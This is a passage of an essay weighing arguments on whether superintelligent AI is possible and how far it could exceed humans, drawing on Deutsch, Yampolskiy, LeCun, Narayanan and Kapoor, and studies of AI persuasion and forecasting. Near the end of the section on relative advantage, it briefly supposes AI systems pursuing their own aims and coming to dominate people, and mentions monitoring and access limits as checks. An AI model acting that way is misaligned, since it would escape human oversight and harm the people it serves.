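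However, people's abilities vary widely. Patel asked Deutsch whether Yudkowsky's village idiot could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and could not reliably add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such differences are in software. He compared them to the case of a friend who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel found it mysterious that people would choose both to do badly on tests and to take worse-paid jobs. Deutsch's answer reconciles the theory with these differences, but it makes the theory a claim about what a brain could do after a different upbringing, which is very hard to test. If some healthy people could never learn quantum computing however long they tried, then either those people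 are below the threshold or understanding comes in degrees, in which case a mind could have more of it than any person has.

Language may also look more like a threshold in hindsight than it did at the time. An observer who knew only apes might have described early human speech as a slightly better set of calls, and would have had no reason to expect cities. The limits of a number system can be similarly hard for its users to see. Ten digits can express every whole number but not a half without some further device, and people who had never thought of fractions would not notice the omission.

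### What "in principle" can hide

By the estimate in the previous section, a single H100 chip performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations in one second. A person doing one operation a second, without ever sleeping, would need about 32 million years to do as many. All eight billion people on Earth, dividing the work perfectly, would need about 35 hours. To match a hundred thousand such chips running for a month, everyone on Earth would have to work for about a billion years.

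Examples like this occur even in elementary logic. A truth table tests whether a formula is true in every possible case, and the Stanford entry uses it to illustrate a procedure that a person can apply by rote. Each simple statement in the formula can be true or false, so *n* statements give 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Three statements need eight rows and ten need 1,024, but fifty need about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>. At one row a second, that would take some 36 million years, so nobody with only a pencil could finish the table, even if they could in theory.

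Deutsch accepts all of this. He agrees that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he claims that speed and memory are the only limits on what people can think, and that the technology that gives machines more of both will also give people more. For example, anyone can run the fifty-statement table on a computer. That is a fair answer to the arithmetic, as long as people have access to the machines and can keep up with them while using them.

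Häggström thinks the concession gives up nearly everything that matters. Deutsch had written that people and AIs would be equal "in every important sense", and Häggström objects that robots capable of exterminating humanity would be unequal to it in at least one important sense. He adds that if universality determined who wins a contest, he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. His commenter replied that Deutsch had never claimed people were safe from robots, and Deutsch does say that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". Häggström's objection refutes the phrase "in every important sense" but not the narrower claim about understanding.

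The narrower claim still allows a very large gap between AI and humans. The same commenter quotes Elliot Temple, who shares Deutsch's view, as estimating that an AI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. By that estimate, an AI with fifty thousand times the power might outdo the tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, though Deutsch would still call it a person.

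### Following the steps and understanding the result

The fourth condition on the Stanford list is a bigger problem than the shortage of time. The Church–Turing thesis covers only procedures that need no insight, so it can't show that someone who carries one out has gained any. Several replies to the forum post develop this point. One refers to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. His answers may be perfect, but he doesn't understand them. The same commenter imagines teaching his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of logic. The boy could perform every operation that a computer can, but he would not know why, and if he forgot a step he could not work it out again.

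Another participant replied that the objection does not apply to Deutsch's claim, because he separates being able to compute anything from being able to explain anything. He thinks computers already do the first and have not begun to do the second. The reply is correct and clears up a common confusion, but it also means that the evidence for universal computation does not support Deutsch's claim about explanation. That claim is a conjecture, because computer science has no theory of universal explanation comparable to its well-tested theory of universal computation, and people can't check for themselves whether there are ideas they are unable to think of.

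Some ideas, like the long proof in the previous section, might also be too large for human working memory. A person can store the parts on paper, but has to bring them back to mind to see how they affect one another. Suppose a theory has 10,000 parts and any of them may affect any other. There are about 50 million pairs, which someone could inspect in a year and a half at one per second without rest. If the parts interact in threes, there are about 167 billion combinations, which would take more than 5,000 years at the same rate, and the person would forget the first ones long before finishing. A mind that differed only in having enough memory to hold all the parts could have an idea that the person never would.

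### Tasks that no human could learn

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disputes universality on different grounds. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), he gave the Church–Turing thesis as the reason some experts regard the human level as special, and noted that the thesis assumes infinite resources. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so humans do not qualify if some agent can learn even one task that no human can.

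Yampolskiy lists several tasks that people may be unable to learn. Programs can estimate what a person's face looks like from a voice recording, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says people effectively cannot handle four dimensions. When people try to find the longest route in the travelling salesman problem instead of the shortest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. For cases that are harder to judge, Yampolskiy proposes estimating how fast an average person learns the task and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

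His most vivid example comes from another AI researcher, Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines cutting them and reconnecting them through a device that puts them in a random but fixed order. He is sure that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if this were done in infancy, because it assumes that neighbouring signals come from neighbouring points. A learning program without that assumption would do equally well with either arrangement, though it might need more examples. In a later paper, described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, LeCun and colleagues argue that the brain covers only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

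Yampolskiy shows that unaided humans are more specialised than they feel, but his conclusion depends heavily on how he defines AGI. His definition makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence, as he accepts, and so requires far more of an AGI than the usual definitions do. Probably no physical machine would qualify either, since every machine has a finite memory and one with more memory could learn something that would not fit in it. Hassabis similarly accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, while granting that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

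Most of the examples also don't concern understanding. Nobody can tell from looking at a retina whether someone smokes, but people wrote the program that can, and they can investigate which features of the image it relies on. LeCun's patient might never see properly with the scrambled nerve, but LeCun has explained what is wrong with it, and an engineer could build a second device to put the signals back in order.

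### How people extend their grasp

Defenders of universality have a good answer to the problem of working memory: it limits how many items a person can hold in mind, but not how much each item contains. The kindergarten boy could not have followed group theory, a branch of algebra, but as an adult he can, because years of study have turned long chains of reasoning into single ideas. The theory with 10,000 parts may look just as manageable once somebody has found the twenty concepts that organise it. Scientific progress often takes this form, and students now learn in a term what took its discoverers decades.

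Not everything can be compressed. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> binary descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description. This only slightly weakens Deutsch's argument, because a typical string has no pattern for a superintelligence to understand either, and it could only store the digits. Ideas that can be compressed, but not enough to fit in a human mind, would be a more serious problem for him, though nobody knows whether any important ones exist.

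People can also understand more by dividing the work among themselves. A large scientific project may depend on thousands of specialists who couldn't do each other's work, and on instruments that detect what human senses can't. When a computer completes the fifty-statement truth table, a logician can know the answer and understand why the method works without having looked at most of the rows. Defenders count all of this as human understanding, but a sceptic can reply that the knowledge belongs to the whole system of people and machines. As AI systems take over more of the specialists' work, humans could be left knowing only that the result is probably right.

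### What remains in dispute

Both sides can agree that machines may become enormously faster than people and hold far more in memory, but they disagree about which people to compare with the machines. Deutsch expects people to improve their own brains with the same technology, so they will still be able to think anything an AI can. One commenter on the forum post half agrees. He says that if better hardware merged gradually with his brain, his future self could come to understand anything, but could not explain it to him as he is now, any more than he could explain semiconductor physics to himself at five. Those who take the animal comparison seriously mean people with the brains they have today, while Deutsch includes everything people might build and become. He could therefore be right even if machines hopelessly outclassed an unaided person.

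They also disagree about whether there is a further change in kind to come. The only known case is the one that produced humans, and we can't tell from one case whether it was the last. A successful theory produced by an AI would count against Deutsch if capable people failed to understand it however well it was explained to them, and researchers have begun to test whether people can acquire the knowledge encoded in superhuman systems. But he could always answer that the students needed more time, more memory or a better explanation. This makes his view hard to refute, which is awkward for a follower of Popper, who thought theories should be open to refutation.

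## The case that more intelligence would bring only a limited advantage

A machine could score far higher than people on tests and still achieve only a little more than they do. That would happen if performance on the tasks that matter has an upper limit and people, with their tools, are already close to it. This view could be right even if Deutsch's claim that human minds are universal is wrong, as long as something other than intelligence, such as time, data or luck, usually determines the result.

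### Where human power comes from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, will spread over decades and stay under human control. They object to diagrams like Yudkowsky's partly because nobody has a well-defined way to compare species on one scale. Their larger objection is that the diagrams rank intelligence, when the quantity that matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. In that sense, they argue, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

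Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who act with its help. They grant that people are slow, and that someone who plays chess alongside a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think speed matters in few real-world tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

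The history is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Biology hardly changed between ancestral and modern humans, so it can't explain the difference between them. But it did change between the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans, and chimpanzees have gained very little power from living near human tools. Someone also has to invent the technology, and a machine that did so faster than people could would gain power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The chess example is also a problem for their argument, because a player who can only accept the program's moves is as strong as the program but contributes nothing and can't tell when to overrule it.

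Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and do not guess what might come after it. They do not claim that AI progress will stop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects much of even this limited account. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both the "speed limits" on progress and the idea that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

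Narayanan and Kapoor also make a testable prediction that there are relatively few real-world tasks in which machines will outperform people by as much as they do in chess. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which remains however good the forecaster is because the events themselves are partly random. They say trained people are already near the limit in two tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

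Chance limits how accurate a forecaster can be, however intelligent. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events that each have a 70 per cent chance, someone who always says 70 per cent will average 0.21, and someone who always says 60 per cent will average 0.22. More intelligence can't bring the average below 0.21 unless the forecaster also knows more about the events. Someone with better polling might separate the near-certain cases from the doubtful ones and score well under 0.21. Some of the error that looks irreducible therefore comes from missing information, and an AI system could remove part of it by reading far more than any person can.

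### The debate over diminishing returns

In 2026 the argument widened from particular tasks to intelligence in general. In July, just after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim that had been open for 87 years, the economist Noah Smith was willing to say on his blog, Noahpinion, that superintelligence had arrived. He asked why the world had changed so little. Most people still commuted, sat at a computer and collected a pay cheque, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. He quoted Clifford Sosin, who also thinks superintelligence is here and calls it "kind of incremental", and Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions for its slow effect.

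Others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI can do, suggested in March that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. He allowed that people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have faster processing and unlimited working memory, but he thought people could get most of those advantages from external tools. Smith had proposed something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that on where to have lunch Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person, perhaps because nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch.

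The idea of a bound has some mathematical support. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones and revises the weights as evidence comes in. Averaged over all computable environments, its way of predicting makes the fewest possible mistakes, so there is a best possible use of a given set of data. Chollet may be right that intelligence can only improve so far, but no real machine can run AIXI, and nobody has measured how close people come to it.

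AI's small effect on the economy so far is also weak evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. If technology spreads this slowly, the economy would look much the same a year or two after superintelligence arrived, whether or not intelligence had diminishing returns.

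Smith himself does not expect the gains to be small. He thinks machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, but notes that firms can build more data centres and run more AI workers whenever they like, whereas the number of human workers depends on the birth rate. Like Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence, this argument depends on the number of AIs, and it would hold even if each one were no more capable than a clever person.

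### Kinds of ceiling

Performance at noughts and crosses has a ceiling, because two players who make no mistakes always draw. A ten-year-old can learn to make none, so a superintelligence would do no better than draw with the child. Chess must have a ceiling too, since perfect play exists, but nobody has found it, and programs have gone far past the best human players without reaching it. The advantage that greater intelligence could bring to a task depends on how far human performance is below the ceiling, and for most real tasks nobody knows how far that is.

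In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error doubles every two days. If measurements became 1,000 times more accurate, the error would take about ten doublings to grow back to its old size, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. This would extend the forecast by about 20 days. A second thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days. If small errors doubled faster than large ones, the gains would be even smaller. At present, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

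Better reasoning can get more out of existing readings, but it can't supply the missing ones. Sosin argues that in complex systems generally, a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but does not produce new facts. On the other hand, people often manage without a forecast. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town on a given day next year, but builders still put roofs on houses, and insurers make money by relying on averages.

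Other problems are hard because the number of possible solutions grows so quickly. In the travelling salesman problem, 20 cities allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> different round trips. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need nearly two years, and adding one city would multiply the time by 20. A superintelligence that checked every route would need to make just as many checks, but delivery firms plan their routes without checking them all. Genewein and colleagues, who include such problems in a table of limits on superintelligence, warn that these limits are often worst cases and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation. Their table also includes the limits of logic. No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, but programmers can tell for many of the programs they write.

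Good approximations mean that a problem's formal difficulty rarely rules out a useful answer, but they also leave less for greater intelligence to improve. If a simple rule of thumb already finds a route within 1 per cent of the shortest, a superintelligence can improve on it by no more than 1 per cent.

Experiments take time that faster thinking can't remove. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test, a machine that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to eight. Genewein and colleagues note that anything people can't simulate precisely enough, including organisms, economies and societies, has to be studied at its own pace, and that building things also takes time and energy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and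 correction, but this took over two decades because companies could not safely let cars that drove badly practise on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that societies would, or should, allow rapid experiments on people.

A more intelligent machine would still save time by choosing better experiments. If most candidate drugs fail and the machine could pick out the good ones beforehand, it would save the years that people now spend testing the failures. How much time it could save depends on how well anyone can predict a drug's effects without trying it, which is again limited by missing facts.

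Physics rules out unlimited intelligence, but the limits it sets are much further away. Signals cannot travel faster than light, but light is millions of times faster than a nerve signal. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. The brain's 20 watts could therefore power about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Even if each arithmetic operation erased a hundred bits, that would allow 70,000 times the brain's estimated thousand trillion operations a second.

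A list like this is also hard to turn into predictions. Genewein and colleagues say that it does not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Showing that one of these is impossible would take an argument specific to that problem.

### Persuasion

*AI is not normal technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, said that events would likely disprove their predictions about persuasion and forecasting. There is now much better evidence on both subjects than there was in 2025.

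Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a stranger for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the stranger was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift that each group produced, compared with a non-political chat.

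| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did not become significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

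When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the restriction, it also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI seems to have won by making more arguments than people could type, not by making arguments that nobody else could have thought of. That is an advantage of speed rather than quality, but it counts against the view that speed matters in few real tasks.

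In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds as worded, but only because it is limited to persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. But an AI moved opinions more than 50% further than elite debaters did, which shows that trained people are not near the limit of ordinary persuasion by text.

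Persuasion may be limited even more by how quickly its effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger. In ordinary life, an AI would first have to get people to read its messages for 14 minutes, and would often be competing with friends and family they already trust.

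### Forecasting

AI systems have caught up with trained human forecasters but have not clearly passed them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had probably matched the people with the best forecasting records on the institute's own test. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench asks for the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the systems cannot have seen the answers in training. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest come from databases.

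Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable.

Live contests avoid the problem. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition in forecasting public events, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likewise describes recent tournament results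 as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 0.26 in the summer season, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

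Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern if trained people are close to the limit, because the machines would improve quickly and then level off at about the same performance as those people. But machines that were about to overtake people would look the same at this stage. The change between spring and summer was not statistically significant, so it can't show which is happening.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, found that none of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the market price that came with the question. An AI system and the median of the superforecasters came closest. This suggests a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, though it may reflect only the limit of the information that traders already have.

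There are reasons to expect AI forecasters to go further. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week, and that one system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Some of the systems' faults are mundane, such as being unable to open certain web pages, which suggests that they have not reached their limit. They are weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and experts think they still lag behind the top superforecasters.

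For now, the forecasting prediction stands. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, but they did not say how large a lead would be meaningful. They also admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration, which means stating probabilities that do not match how often events happen.

### Advantage over a rival

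A ceiling limits what a mind can achieve on its own, but success in a contest depends on how much better it does than its opponent. Humans came to dominate other animals long before anyone could forecast next week's weather or cure most diseases. Mammoth hunters faced the same unpredictable weather as the mammoths and only had to plan somewhat better than their prey.

Small advantages also add up. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even bet will be ahead only a little more than half the time after 100 bets, but about 98 per cent of the time after 10,000. The Hindustan Times reports that one developer at Preseen, a forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He was probably lucky as well as skilled, since his return was the sixth-best in the market's history and newspapers do not report on traders who lose small sums.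 But a forecaster can clearly be close to the limit of what anyone can know and still win a lot of money from people slightly further from it.

A limit on how well something can be done protects the weaker side only if that side has reached the limit too, as a child can in noughts and crosses. Few real conflicts are like that, and the stronger side can often change how the conflict is fought, as people did when they used weapons and traps against wolves.

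Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a powerful AI would face people who have AI of their own. If both sides use similar systems, most of the advantage cancels out. Hackenburg and colleagues are less confident that access would be equal, and suggest that influence could shift to whoever has the best systems or to the companies that supply them. The argument also assumes that the systems do what their users want. If many of them pursued their own aims, people would have to rely on the same tools they were trying to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor think that auditing, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access would prevent this.

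If the argument from relative advantage is right and a modest lead is enough to win, machines could come to dominate people without being nearly as far above them as people are above mice. Limits on what intelligence can achieve would still matter, though, because people would have time to notice what a machine was doing and respond if it had to wait for experiments and factories.

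## Whether intelligence is one quantity, and how a gap could be measured

Comparing the sizes of two gaps in intelligence requires a common scale. Several critics say no such scale exists, because minds differ in many separate abilities.

### The view that there is nothing to exceed

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If intelligence were a single dimension, he writes, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla by it. Nobody can, because zoologists have many measures of particular kinds of thinking but none of intelligence as a whole. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly compares minds to symphonies, which differ in melody and instruments as well as in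 loudness.

He also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people. Machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any person, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly reasons that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. But a general machine would only have to beat people, who are also a compromise, and it could use far more power than a brain's 20 watts. The prediction also fits poorly with his first point, because if one machine did do everything better than people, most of us would understand what it meant to call it smarter.

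The computer scientist Davis (2014) raised a narrower objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. Davis noted that Bostrom's equations for the growth of intelligence treat it as one quantity with a definite value. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought that important parts of the argument depended on it, such as the expectation that machines would move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. We can measure processing speed, memory and brain size, but we don't know how they relate to intelligence in different species, since we have "no useful measure or even definition of intelligence across animals".

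*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that Bostrom never said intelligence could be infinite. But Davis had allowed for limits as remote as the size of the universe, and dropping the word "infinite" does not supply the missing measure.

In the same paragraph of his review, Davis agrees that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse, and calls this "true and important". But if no measure covers both a man and a mouse, it is hard to see what makes one difference larger than the other. He presumably means that a man can solve nearly every kind of problem a mouse can and a vast number that it can't, whereas Einstein and the village idiot share most of their abilities. Comparing lists of abilities in this way doesn't require a scale.

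The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why a single scale is so hard to construct. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. An overall score requires sorting an enormous number of possible goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. They argue that if one way of doing this gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

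Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange" as well: far better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to errors that hardly any person would make. This uneven profile, which many writers call jagged, is the main practical obstacle to ranking machines against people. Image classifiers, for example, can recognise objects under a wide range of conditions but fail after a change to the picture that people can't see. Experiments later found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't detect, though some critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one absurd mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions do not show that people are. By the same reasoning, a high score on one kind of test does not show that a system has broad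 ability.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the chess champion

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder reports that he gave chess as an example of how specialised people are, saying "we suck" at it because we lack the memory to explore many lines of play at once. Hassabis replied that it was amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, let alone science and the Boeing 747.

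LeCun then put his side in writing with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because a programmer can write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. They also think that calling human intelligence general is circular, because people who do so define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it.

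LeCun and Hassabis could both be right, because LeCun is talking about playing a game and Hassabis about inventing one. Neither position rules out a large gap between machines and people, and LeCun's chess example is a case of one. Goldfeder and colleagues even propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the field's goal, meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. A system that had already learned to exceed humans at all of those things would come close to the usual definition of superintelligence.

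Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best for every problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to guess the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right exactly half the time, so intelligence gives no advantage. A measure that counted all possible problems equally would therefore rate all minds the same. Any measure that ranks them has to give some problems more weight than others, which means that much of the dispute about whether intelligence is one quantity is about who chooses the weights.

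### What the comparison with chimpanzees establishes

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not a simple quantity and cite Davis's review as an example of this criticism. They answer that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans can "blow chimpanzees out of the water".

The reply does show that one mind can be clearly ahead of another without a common scale. Suppose one mind scores 6 and 6 on two abilities and another scores 3 and 1. Whatever weights we give the abilities, the first mind is ahead, and if ratios of these scores mean anything, it is ahead by a factor of between two and six. Now suppose one mind scores 5 and 1 and the other scores 2 and 4. With equal weights they tie. Doubling the weight of the first ability puts the first mind ahead by 11 to 8, and doubling the weight of the second puts the other ahead by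 10 to 7. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y can therefore rank two minds differently only when each mind is better at something.

Superintelligence, defined as exceeding humans in virtually all domains, is mostly a case of the first kind. People could recognise it without agreeing on how much weight to give each domain. A few exceptions would matter little, just as squirrels' memory for acorns matters little to the human lead over squirrels.

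The reply leaves open whether machines will ever have such a profile. Current systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, predicts that weak AIs will have this mixture and that strong AIs will fall "well outside the human capability range". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that AGI would still have uneven abilities, but that even the weakest would be enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably remain better at some things for as long as their brains differ from machines in design. Observers could test these predictions by tracking what AI systems do worst compared with people.

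The reply also gives no size for the gap between humans and chimpanzees, so it can't show what an equally large gap above humans would be. And it treats the human lead as a lead in intelligence, although language and culture may account for much of it.

### Rank, difference and multiple

An ordinal scale gives only rank. On Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, each mineral scratches those below it, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The steps are unequal, since by direct measurement corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond about four times as hard as corundum. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are meaningful too, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio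 scale, such as length, has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful as well.

Different versions of the claim about AI require different scales. "More intelligent than any person" requires only that minds can be ranked. "As far above us as we are above mice" compares two differences, so it requires an interval scale. "Twice as intelligent", "orders of magnitude more intelligent" and Chalmers's steps of 10 per cent all require a ratio scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds can at least be put in order. Order alone isn't enough, because a curve has a definite shape only if distances along both axes are meaningful.

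On an ordinal scale, any numbers will do as long as they keep the order. We could give a mouse 1, a person 2 and a machine 3, which puts the machine exactly as far above the person as the person is above the mouse. Without any change in the three minds, we could instead give them 1, 2 and 1,000, which makes the machine's lead over the person 998 times the person's lead over the mouse, or 1, 999 and 1,000, which makes it 1/998 of that lead.

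The same freedom in scoring can turn a small gap in intelligence, where each point has a large effect, into a large gap where each point has a small effect. The table shows three imaginary scientists and two ways of scoring their intelligence.

| Scientist | First scale | Second scale | Discoveries in a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 101 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 102 | 100 | 100 |

On the first scale, C is only 2 per cent ahead of A, but each extra point multiplies discoveries by ten. On the second, C is a hundred times as intelligent as A, and discoveries rise in proportion to intelligence. Both scales predict the same number of discoveries for everyone, so evidence about scientists' work could not favour either. Yudkowsky's line, which puts Einstein next to the village idiot, and Alexander's, which puts him far away, could describe the same people.

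The choice of scale matters once someone assumes that progress along it is steady. Suppose a machine has reached C's level. If it gains one point a year on the first scale, it will be capable of 1,000 discoveries a year from now. If it gains ten points a year on the second, it will be capable of 110. "AI is improving steadily" is therefore a different forecast on each scale, which is why Davis was right to worry about equations for intelligence. Inferring a date from the distance between two points on such a scale also requires assuming a speed.

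### Measures that compare machines with people

IQ is the most familiar measure. Test designers give a set of puzzles to a large sample of people and convert each person's rank into a score, so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent of people. Because scores reflect how rare a performance is among people, the size of the population limits the scale. Among eight billion people, the highest score would be about 195, and no test could measure it reliably. It would therefore be meaningless to say that a machine had an IQ of 1,000.

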